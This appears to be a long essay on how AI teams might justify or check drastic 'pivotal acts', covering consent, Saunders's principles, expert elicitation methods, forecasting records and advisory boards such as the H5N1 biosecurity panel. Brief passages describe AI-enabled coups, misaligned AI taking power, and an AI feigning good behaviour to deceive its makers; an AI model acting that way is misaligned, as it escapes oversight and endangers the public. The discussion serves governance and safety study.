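Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which would include devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable hardware running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own territories, the world would have the same protection, but each participant would have a chance to spot a mistake and could refuse to do its part. Critch admits that the coordination would be very hard and doesn't predict that it would succeed.

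A commenter on the essay points out that "safer" can mean less harm from one source or less harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the potential harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing let the disease do much more harm. Outside checks could likewise make a careful AI project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but slow it so much that a careless rival causes one instead. The commenter concludes that adding any unnecessary step "seems like suicide" when a careful team is actually building AGI.

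This is an argument against almost any outside input at the last moment, and it is a strong argument against consulting a slow or badly informed committee. But it applies only to unnecessary steps, and a review is necessary if it finds a fatal flaw in the AI that the team has missed.

Another complaint is that the process sounds gentler only because its supporters leave the details vague. Somebody has to control the pulse devices, watch the world's computers, and decide what happens to a country that refuses to take part, and a coalition of states can be tyrannical too. Even so, more people would have agreed to the plan than if one company had acted alone, and more people could still stop it.

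The word "pivotal" may distort the discussion. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* thinks the term nudges people to invent heroic actions, although complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Arbital's definition deliberately excludes modest improvements, such as a step that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%. Such a step is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Anyone who searches only for pivotal acts will therefore overlook a plan in which twenty institutions each contribute one percentage point.

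### Who has a claim to be asked

Whether the plan would work is a separate question from whether a team may carry it out without the agreement of the people whose lives it would change.

Many democratic theorists start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), trace it to the Roman law code of Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire fires sulfur into the atmosphere from a giant gun in Texas to cool the planet. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Texas doesn't mind and the US government hardly notices. The countries that lose have no lawful way to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Critch predicts a similar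 reaction to a pivotal act, because people who have no say in a decision that threatens them will look for other ways to stop it.

The philosopher Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates a demanding version of the principle from his 2007 article on who should have a vote. That version gives a vote to everyone who will probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He counts possible decisions because nobody can tell whom the actual decision will affect until it is made. Since almost anything might affect almost anyone, this version would let everybody in the world vote on everything.

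Critics find this demanding version absurd for ordinary politics because it would give a farmer in Peru a vote on Danish school budgets. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. But a pivotal act would affect everyone, so common sense agrees with the demanding version in that case. The narrower version doesn't help the team either, because no company has the legal authority to destroy other people's chips. By that standard, the company has no decision to put to a vote and may not carry out the act.

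Future people are harder to include, since they can't vote. Parents can speak for their children, but Goodin doubts anyone can feel the same responsibility for hundreds of descendants they will never meet. He concludes that the interests of future people must limit what present majorities may decide. One limit is that no electorate may take away a later electorate's freedom to make its own laws, just as John Stuart Mill thought nobody could sell themselves into slavery.

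By this reasoning, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorise a team to fix humanity's values forever. But extinction would take away future people's freedom more completely than any law could. Goodin's limit therefore seems to allow a team to prevent a catastrophe, but not to settle anything else.

Nobody can organise a worldwide vote on an AI company's plans, but the principle also allows weaker kinds of influence. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak before a council and a duty on decision makers to examine how their choice will affect others. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that countries gave everyone the vote very late, after earlier steps such as limiting the ruler's arbitrary power and then making the ruler accountable. An AI team could take both steps now by accepting limits on what it may do and answering to someone outside the team.

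### Can a rescue excuse the lack of consent?

In a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin points out that the all-affected principle determines only who should vote on the matters that a vote should settle. Other principles have to determine which matters those are, and emergencies may be an exception. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim without asking, and firefighters may break down a door.

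Defenders of pivotal acts reason similarly. They would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, they think the task falls to whoever is in a position to act when AGI arrives. They also accept that a small group must not decide how the future goes. They argue that it would have been a tragedy if the ancient Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and that we have no reason to think our own are final. They therefore think the team should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that lets humanity change its mind.

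This is a serious answer, and it fits Goodin's limit on binding future people. But the comparison with the surgeon is weak in several ways. The surgeon can't ask the unconscious patient, performs a standard operation that other surgeons have tested, and gains no power over the patient. If the operation goes wrong, a court can examine what happened. A team that carries out a pivotal act would be using an untested method on billions of people it could have asked, and if it succeeded, it might be too powerful for any court to judge.

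Outsiders would also struggle to tell such a rescue from a coup. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that do the same work may not refuse. A commenter on the work adds that such a group would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The group would have to trust its AI systems with the takeover, and it couldn't easily use other people to control them. The same would be true of a well-meaning team that secretly carried out a pivotal act.

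A team's promise to hand back power afterwards is therefore worth little unless someone else can enforce it. The enforcers would need that ability before the act, because the team could refuse to grant it afterwards.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* offers rules for people in this position. Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. He began thinking about the rules when the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, whose highest risk level, "Critical", covered models that could endanger humanity. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew had reached that level, and a senior executive asked whether the company might want to. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release such a model unless it first reduced the risk.

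Saunders's first principle is to seek as broad and legitimate an authority for a decision as the circumstances allow. Ideally this would include the legislature, people in other countries, and the public. At a minimum, it means involving people with no conflict of interest. He doesn't trust even those who have worked hard to make a system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong.

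He accepts that a lack of time or the risk of leaks can limit how many people a team consults. But the fear of leaks should not be "a trump card applicable in every circumstance". A team that relies on it should be able to describe a specific threat, based on actual intelligence about its adversaries. The team can also ask about hypothetical situations well before they arise, which reveals much less.

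The second principle is not to impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, since a small error in the estimates could reverse the result. Ten times might be enough, if the team is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by that much. Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A precise theory of the technology ranks next, followed by a safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts and that testing supports, and then extensive tests that fail to find dangerous abilities. An argument that no independent person has examined ranks second to last, and "vibes" rank last.

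Saunders takes many of his examples from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end all life. Calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not, so Saunders could have accepted the test. He thinks that even a one in 1,000 chance of that catastrophe would probably have been too high.

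Another principle is not to give power to people nobody can hold to account. Leo Szilárd, who had helped start the American bomb project, later petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

These rules allow force in some cases. Saunders lists sabotage among the alternatives to a race, such as the wartime attacks on heavy water production in Norway and the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He would not condone sabotaging an AI project today, and he thinks only a government should ever do it, and only against someone behaving recklessly. Critch similarly thinks humanity should have some means of shutting down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build it.

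### Forty-eight hours

A hypothetical team believes its AI could disable every rival project. The team learns that a reckless competitor will switch on a more powerful system in 48 hours. It estimates a 50% chance that the competitor's system will cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance that its own action will. The team believes its AI is safe but can't prove it.

If the estimates are right and the action works, waiting is ten times as dangerous as acting. A defender of pivotal acts would say that the team should go ahead, and that hesitating out of respect for procedure would be a terrible mistake. The plan just meets Saunders's margin. But if the team's own risk is really 10%, the ratio falls to five. If the competitor's risk is also only 20%, the ratio falls to two. If the competitor's risk is 8% and the team's is still 10%, acting is more dangerous than waiting.

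The team has reason to expect errors in this direction, because both estimates come from people who built one of the systems and fear the other. Yudkowsky's own arguments should make the team doubt the estimates further. He expects many alignment failures, including an AI behaving well to deceive its makers, to appear only once an AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. If so, tests on weaker systems would be little help in checking the 5% estimate. The team also can't settle the matter by asking its AI for advice, since the advice is only worth having if the AI is already safe. The competitor presumably believes that its own system is safe too, so if sincere belief were enough to justify a first strike by the team, it would also justify one by the competitor.

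Two days is too short for a public consultation, but long enough to show the evidence to a few independent people and ask each of them separately what they think. They should check whether the deadline is real as well as whether the AI is safe, because the deadline is probably easier to test and the whole emergency depends on it. The team can also contact the competitor, or a government with the power to stop it, though this may fail if the competitor is in a hostile country.

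If the reviewers confirm the danger, find no serious fault in the AI and see no lawful way to stop the competitor in time, the moral case for acting becomes much stronger. It would still favour the most limited step that works, such as delaying the competitor's launch for a few weeks, over burning every chip in the world. If nobody outside the team has checked anything, the team should not act. In some cases this rule would stop a team that was right, and everyone would die as a result. But a rule that let every confident team act would also let mistaken teams act, and just one of them could cause the same disaster.

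The team could have made consultation easier by agreeing with outsiders months earlier on who could approve an emergency action, what evidence they would need and which actions would stay forbidden. With the deadline two days away, the team may have been justified in consulting only a few people, but it had no such excuse for asking nobody before then.

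## Expert elicitation

A team with 48 hours to decide can do little more than phone a few independent people and write down what they think. With two or three weeks, it can run an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities or judgments. Hanea, Hemming and Nane explain in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2022) that practitioners use it when a decision is critical and data are missing or uninformative. The experts only advise, but the procedure leaves a record of what each one thought and why, so the team can't easily misremember the advice later.

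### From question to answer

The team could ask a panel of experts for the probability that, if the company publishes the model's weights on 1 March 2027, a single AI-assisted cyberattack causes at least $10 billion of damage before 1 March 2029. The experts should then estimate the same probability assuming the company keeps the weights private. The difference between the two estimates is the risk they think publication would add. "Is this model safe to publish?" is a poor question for a panel because two experts can agree on every fact and still disagree about what "safe" means.

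Small errors of wording can spoil the results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. One early question asked what share of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance. But someone who is sure that progress won't be rapid may still expect 23% of their fellow panelists to describe it as rapid. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the results, after readers noticed the error.

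A precise question can also miss the event that people care about. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the model. A company that wanted to know how likely governments were to intervene would have needed a question that also covered restrictions after release.

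A panel advising on whether to publish a model's weights, for example, needs people who understand the model, people who understand the attacks it might assist, and at least one informed critic of the company. Ideally, someone outside the team chooses the experts.

Each expert studies the evidence and gives a private estimate before hearing anyone else's, which keeps their errors as independent as possible. A facilitator shows the whole panel the estimates and the reasons, without names. The experts discuss them to share evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator pools these into a single figure.

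### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest of the well-known methods, in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously in writing, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. But experts may shift their answers towards the middle just because everybody else is there, and the organisers can mistake this for agreement.

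The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi with one round of revision. Hemming sets out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. To estimate a quantity, such as the damage from an attack, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The best guess comes after the extremes because people who give it first tend to stay too close to it.

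IDEA is cheap enough for a small team because the experts can take part remotely. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested it by randomly dividing 76 participants into eight groups and asking them about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). The outcomes showed that the pooled group estimates were almost always better than the individual ones, and that discussion had improved both.

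Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. A team can combine the methods by running IDEA and then applying Cooke's weights. Because no prescriptive guidance existed, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five protocols for use in healthcare, including these three, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

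### How Cooke's model scores an expert

For each test question, the expert gives three numbers. The expert should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, from the lowest range to the highest.

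The calibration score measures how well the real results fit that pattern. It is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. With N test questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the score is

C = P( χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) )

where χ² follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With 20 questions, a perfect expert has two true answers outside the 90% intervals, one on each side, and scores 1. An expert with six outside, three on each side, and the rest evenly split scores about 0.10. With ten outside, five on each side, the score is about 0.00014. Misses this large are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate.

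The model also scores informativeness, because an expert can be well calibrated by giving intervals too wide to be useful. The score is higher when an expert concentrates their probability in a narrow part of the possible range. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and informativeness scores, and it drops to zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off, often 0.05. At that cut-off, the expert who scored 0.00014 would have no influence on the result, however confident or eminent they were.

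Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison set and judged the weights on the same questions, which favors performance weights. When they set the weights on 80% of the test questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and informativeness. Equal weights did slightly better on calibration alone. The main advantage of Cooke's method is that it gives narrower uncertainty ranges without losing too much accuracy.

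Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, used 49 studies to test whether the high scorers were just lucky. They created imaginary experts by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between real experts were luck, the shuffled panels should have shown equally large differences. They didn't, and the odds against luck were at least a million to one.

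An AI company has more questions for testing experts than most other organisations, because it can ask them to predict the results of internal tests they haven't seen. An expert who accurately predicts how often a model helps with a simulated attack has shown some relevant knowledge, but it is much less clear whether the same expert can judge the chance of a worldwide catastrophe.

### When the pooling rule decides

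Three experts put the chance that a planned step causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The team has promised not to go ahead if the panel's figure is above 5%.

The team stops if it uses the mean of the three estimates, 7.4%, but goes ahead if it uses the median, 2%, or the geometric mean of odds, 1.7%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the facilitator turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root, and turns the result back into a probability.

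The rules also react differently when one expert moves:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 20% | 7.4% | 2% | 1.7% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 40% | 14.0% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001%, 2%, 20% | 7.3% | 2% | 0.17% |

One alarmed expert can greatly raise the mean of a group's risk estimates, and one very confident optimist can lower the geometric mean by a factor of ten. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either estimate is, which is useful if one of those experts misread the question but dangerous if one saw something the others missed.

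The right rule for combining the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each holds a different theory of how advanced AI behaves, and the theories are equally likely to be true, the mean is correct. There is a one in three chance that the risk is 20%, which alone adds 6.7 percentage points to the mean. If the experts share a theory and differ only because of random errors in reading the evidence, the geometric mean is usually better. Disagreements about AI catastrophe look more like differences in theory, so the mean deserves the most attention before an irreversible step.

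Cooke's weights don't remove the problem. If the expert who said 0.1% did badly on the test questions and got no weight, and the other two were weighted equally, the pooled figure would be 11%. If the expert who said 20% were dropped instead, it would be about 1%. A team should therefore choose its rule before it sees any estimates, or it will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the answer it wants. It should also publish or at least keep the separate estimates, since most readers will react very differently to "2%" and "one of our three experts thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe."

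### What panels have got right and wrong about AI

The largest test of structured forecasting on catastrophic risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at about 2%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, which suggests that the groups didn't disagree only because each lacked facts the other had.

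By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting much cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world achieved. The four AI misses are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong.

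Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain for so little work, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended current trends.

The institute also found that the better forecasters didn't agree about the long-term risks. The correlations between short-term accuracy and views on existential risk were all close to zero. So weighting the panel by its members' records, as Cooke recommends, would have barely helped to settle whether the AI risk was nearer 2% or 12%.

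Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with results and found that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks. It was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking. That miss matters because of what Mythos could do with software vulnerabilities a few months later.

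In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. These separate estimates are more useful to a company than one overall number because the company has some influence over how fast AI progresses, and letting AI systems build their successors would make rapid progress more likely.

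Such panels can now include AI systems. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. On a scale where zero means equally good, the AI team scored −1.25, up from −20 a year earlier. By the summer the gap was 0.26 points, which could easily be luck, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places.

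A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the best ten, because the weak systems moved the median away from the truth.

A small company can therefore get a decent second opinion in an afternoon on questions about the next few months. Relying on its own model would be unwise when the question is whether to release that model. Other companies' models would be better, but they were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

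### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

Manhattan Project scientists' fear of setting fire to the atmosphere is a harder case for expert judgment. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked about eight colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, in a reaction that would spread round the world. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did a calculation and found the idea "incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

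Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. The calculation compared the energy fusion would release in very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where the physicists were unsure of a value, they chose the most dangerous one. The losses were larger at every temperature they considered, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to anything near those temperatures. In a report completed in 1946 and quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Konopinski and two colleagues identified Compton scattering as a further safeguard.

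Bethe recalled that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that the danger still haunted Compton after the war. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was supposedly slightly lower.

Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced such a figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that Konopinski's analysis contains no probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton, but Kent doubts there was a misunderstanding because Compton never corrected Buck's article.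 Compton's memoir gives a stricter standard. It says nobody should ever make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or sea (quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test*, 2025, by way of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*).

A proper elicitation would at least have exposed the confusion. Bethe would have put the risk at zero, Compton might have put it at three in a million, and a facilitator would have asked both for their reasons. Fermi's view is less clear. Hours before the July 1945 test, he offered bets on whether it would destroy the world. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension, but according to Ord, Fermi also worried that the new conditions might produce an undiscovered phenomenon.

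Everyone who checked the calculation belonged to the project. This was hard to avoid, since the bomb was secret and the question made no sense to anyone who didn't know about it. A physicist who learned enough to review the work would have become another insider. Outsiders could also be excluded for lacking expertise. When Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, Compton decided not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Hutchins was a legal scholar, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Compton thought he should not ask a lawyer to judge nuclear physics. Hutchins couldn't have checked Fermi's work, but he could have had a reasonable opinion on whether to run the experiment in the middle of a large city.

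Outsiders had to wait until after the war for an explanation. Bethe (1946), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the relevant reactions take millions of years even at the centre of an ordinary star, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees. The physicists were right, and they had good reason to be confident. The particle energies involved were lower than those usual in laboratories, and the physicists could extrapolate down to them using a theory that experiments had always confirmed. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so a panel on AI catastrophe has to give estimates instead of doing a calculation as the bomb's designers could.

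### What a probability leaves open

Those estimates are also very hard to check afterwards. Suppose one expert gives a risky step a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and another gives it 2%. Both expect it to turn out well, so a good outcome shifts the odds between them by only about 2%. It would take hundreds of similar steps to show who was better calibrated, and a catastrophe that ended the world would leave no further steps to observe.

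The shortage of independent experts is a more practical difficulty. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, hope to, or hold shares in them. Others chose the field because they already believed AI was dangerous. Leaving out everyone with an interest would be a mistake, because the tournament's experts, despite their faults, predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. One solution is to let insiders present evidence and answer questions during the discussion, but pool only the estimates of people who gain nothing from either decision.

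Even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell the team whether to go ahead. Kent's main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists who reviewed the danger thought theory ruled it out. They also used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, to calculate upper limits on the risk. They described one of these limits, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

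Kent, who had no part in the review, pointed out that with six billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means 600,000 deaths on average. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaled to the death of everyone, the same standard would allow a yearly risk of no more than about one in 10¹⁵. The reviewers withdrew their reassuring comments. The US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

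The reviewers knew more than enough physics, but they misjudged how much risk the public should bear, which their training didn't cover. By the same arithmetic, the lowest of the three AI experts' estimates, 0.1%, means more than 800,000 deaths on average if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. A team might still argue that waiting is more dangerous, but it would have to compare the two risks openly. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits well before any particular experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in it. For an AI company, that means settling the limit before the panel meets, and with people other than the forecasters, because the public should have a say in how much danger it accepts.

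## Stakeholder panels and advisory boards

People who can speak for the public should judge how much danger it should accept, and forecasters have no special standing to do that. A stakeholder panel is a group chosen to speak for affected groups or fields and to advise on or review a decision. It might include a hospital manager, a security researcher, a trade unionist and a diplomat. Members can question the team's goals as well as its numbers, and a permanent panel can follow one project for years. Many panels have still had little effect, often for reasons anyone could have found in their rules.

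### The rules that matter

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for an AI company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions (including whether they bind the company), and its resources.

The timing of a panel's first meeting affects how easily it can change an irreversible decision. If the panel first meets after the company has trained the model and announced a launch date, saying no means throwing away all that work. An earlier meeting can change the plan with less work lost, though the panel will know less about what the model can do. A team that may publish a model's weights could therefore ask the panel before training which test results should rule out publication, and ask again after testing whether the model has produced any of them.

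Whoever can dismiss a panel's members can also end their opposition without answering it, and fixed terms protect the panel only if somebody can enforce them. On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration fired all 22 members of the board that oversees the US National Science Foundation, by email and without giving a reason, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The members had staggered six-year terms, meant to prevent a complete turnover.

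A panel that sees only a summary of the evidence can do little more than judge the summary. The panel needs the right to ask for documents, question the staff who ran the tests and choose its own experts. Some companies may find it easier to give this access to independent reviewers who work inside the company, known as embedded evaluators, and have them report to the panel.

Publishing a panel's advice gives the panel some influence even if it can't block a decision, because the company then has to explain why it went ahead against that advice. It also lets outsiders see whether the panel does any work. But members may soften criticism they know will become public, and the company may share less information with them.

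### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus were safe to publish. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which are a good model for how flu spreads between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the work, and the teams had already submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The board had 22 voting members, with backgrounds that included biology, medicine, national security and law. It could only advise, and NIH managed it.

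Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight board members received the manuscripts by courier on 12 October, and the whole board then argued for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it recommended that the journals print the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for such a restriction before. Board member Michael Osterholm said, "You can't unring a bell." The government accepted the advice in December.

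But nobody had a way to carry it out. In 2007 the board had urged the government to plan for restricted publication and to identify dangerous projects early, but the government had largely ignored both suggestions. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by academic flu researchers, recommended publishing everything. NIH reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NIH's director told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly, so they could recommend only full publication or none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications.

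New evidence explains part of the reversal. The researchers had clarified that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also feared that withholding the data would damage international cooperation against flu. The minority thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the natural strain, and doubted that health services monitoring outbreaks could use the results soon. The two sides had two days to settle their disagreement about how deadly the virus was. David Relman, who voted against, said he hadn't had enough time to assess some of the new data.

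An AI company could easily end up in the same position. If its panel thinks the weights are too dangerous to publish but wants researchers to benefit from the model, the company needs a working system for giving vetted researchers access. Without one, the panel has to choose between publishing the weights and giving researchers no access at all.

Osterholm, who had voted with the minority, complained afterwards in a letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from a news service that Osterholm publishes, quotes his charge that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He objected, for example, that the experts who explained how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves. NIH's Amy Patterson denied any bias. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the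 H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that the board's members were themselves experts chosen for impartiality, and that Osterholm had received a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and sent no comments.

They may both have been sincere. But NIH had paid for the research and also chose the speakers, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the agenda was fair. NIH also funded some of the members. One of them, Michael Imperiale, voted to publish both papers. He admitted he had thought about the risk of offending NIH by voting against publication, but said he had voted according to his conscience.

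NIH didn't convene the board between November 2012 and July 2014, when it told 11 of the 23 voting members that it was replacing them. In CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, NIH calls the replacements routine rotation and notes that it had extended the members' terms several times. Relman had "some suspicion" that members' opinions had played a part but no evidence, and Paul Keim, a former chair who was also leaving, rejected the idea. Even if Keim was right, NIH had been able to keep the board from advising for 20 months by not calling a meeting.

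The affair mainly changed the timing of later reviews. In 2006 another NIH panel had asked for research into how bird flu might start spreading between people, and one of its members recalled that the potential for misuse "didn't really surface". Under a policy released by the government on 29 March 2012, agencies had to look for such dangers in the projects they funded while the work was still under way. Keim pointed out that the policy did not require a disinterested party to carry out the review.

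### A balloon over Kiruna

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to release a small amount of particles high in the atmosphere and study how they behave. The results would have helped scientists judge solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019. DSG's *Publications*, a page from a nonprofit whose founder sat on the committee, describes the committee's task as advising whether the experiment should go ahead and on what conditions, including what consultation it needed.

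On paper, this committee was stronger than the biosecurity board. The Keutsch Group's researchers planned to test the balloon at Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, and promised not to fly unless the committee formally recommended it. They asked for an answer either way by 15 February. The test would have released no particles, and they estimated that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019, so the physical risk was ordinary.

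Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and nobody had consulted them. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute, found that the Saami Council learned of the flight from a network of Indigenous campaigners who already opposed geoengineering. In late February the Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to demand cancellation. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight in agreement with Harvard, as The Harvard Crimson reported. The committee recommended no flights in Sweden until the public there, including Indigenous people, had been given a proper say. That consultation never took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced the end of the project. The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, told the news service E&E, in an email quoted by Scientific American,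 that it was time to pursue other research.

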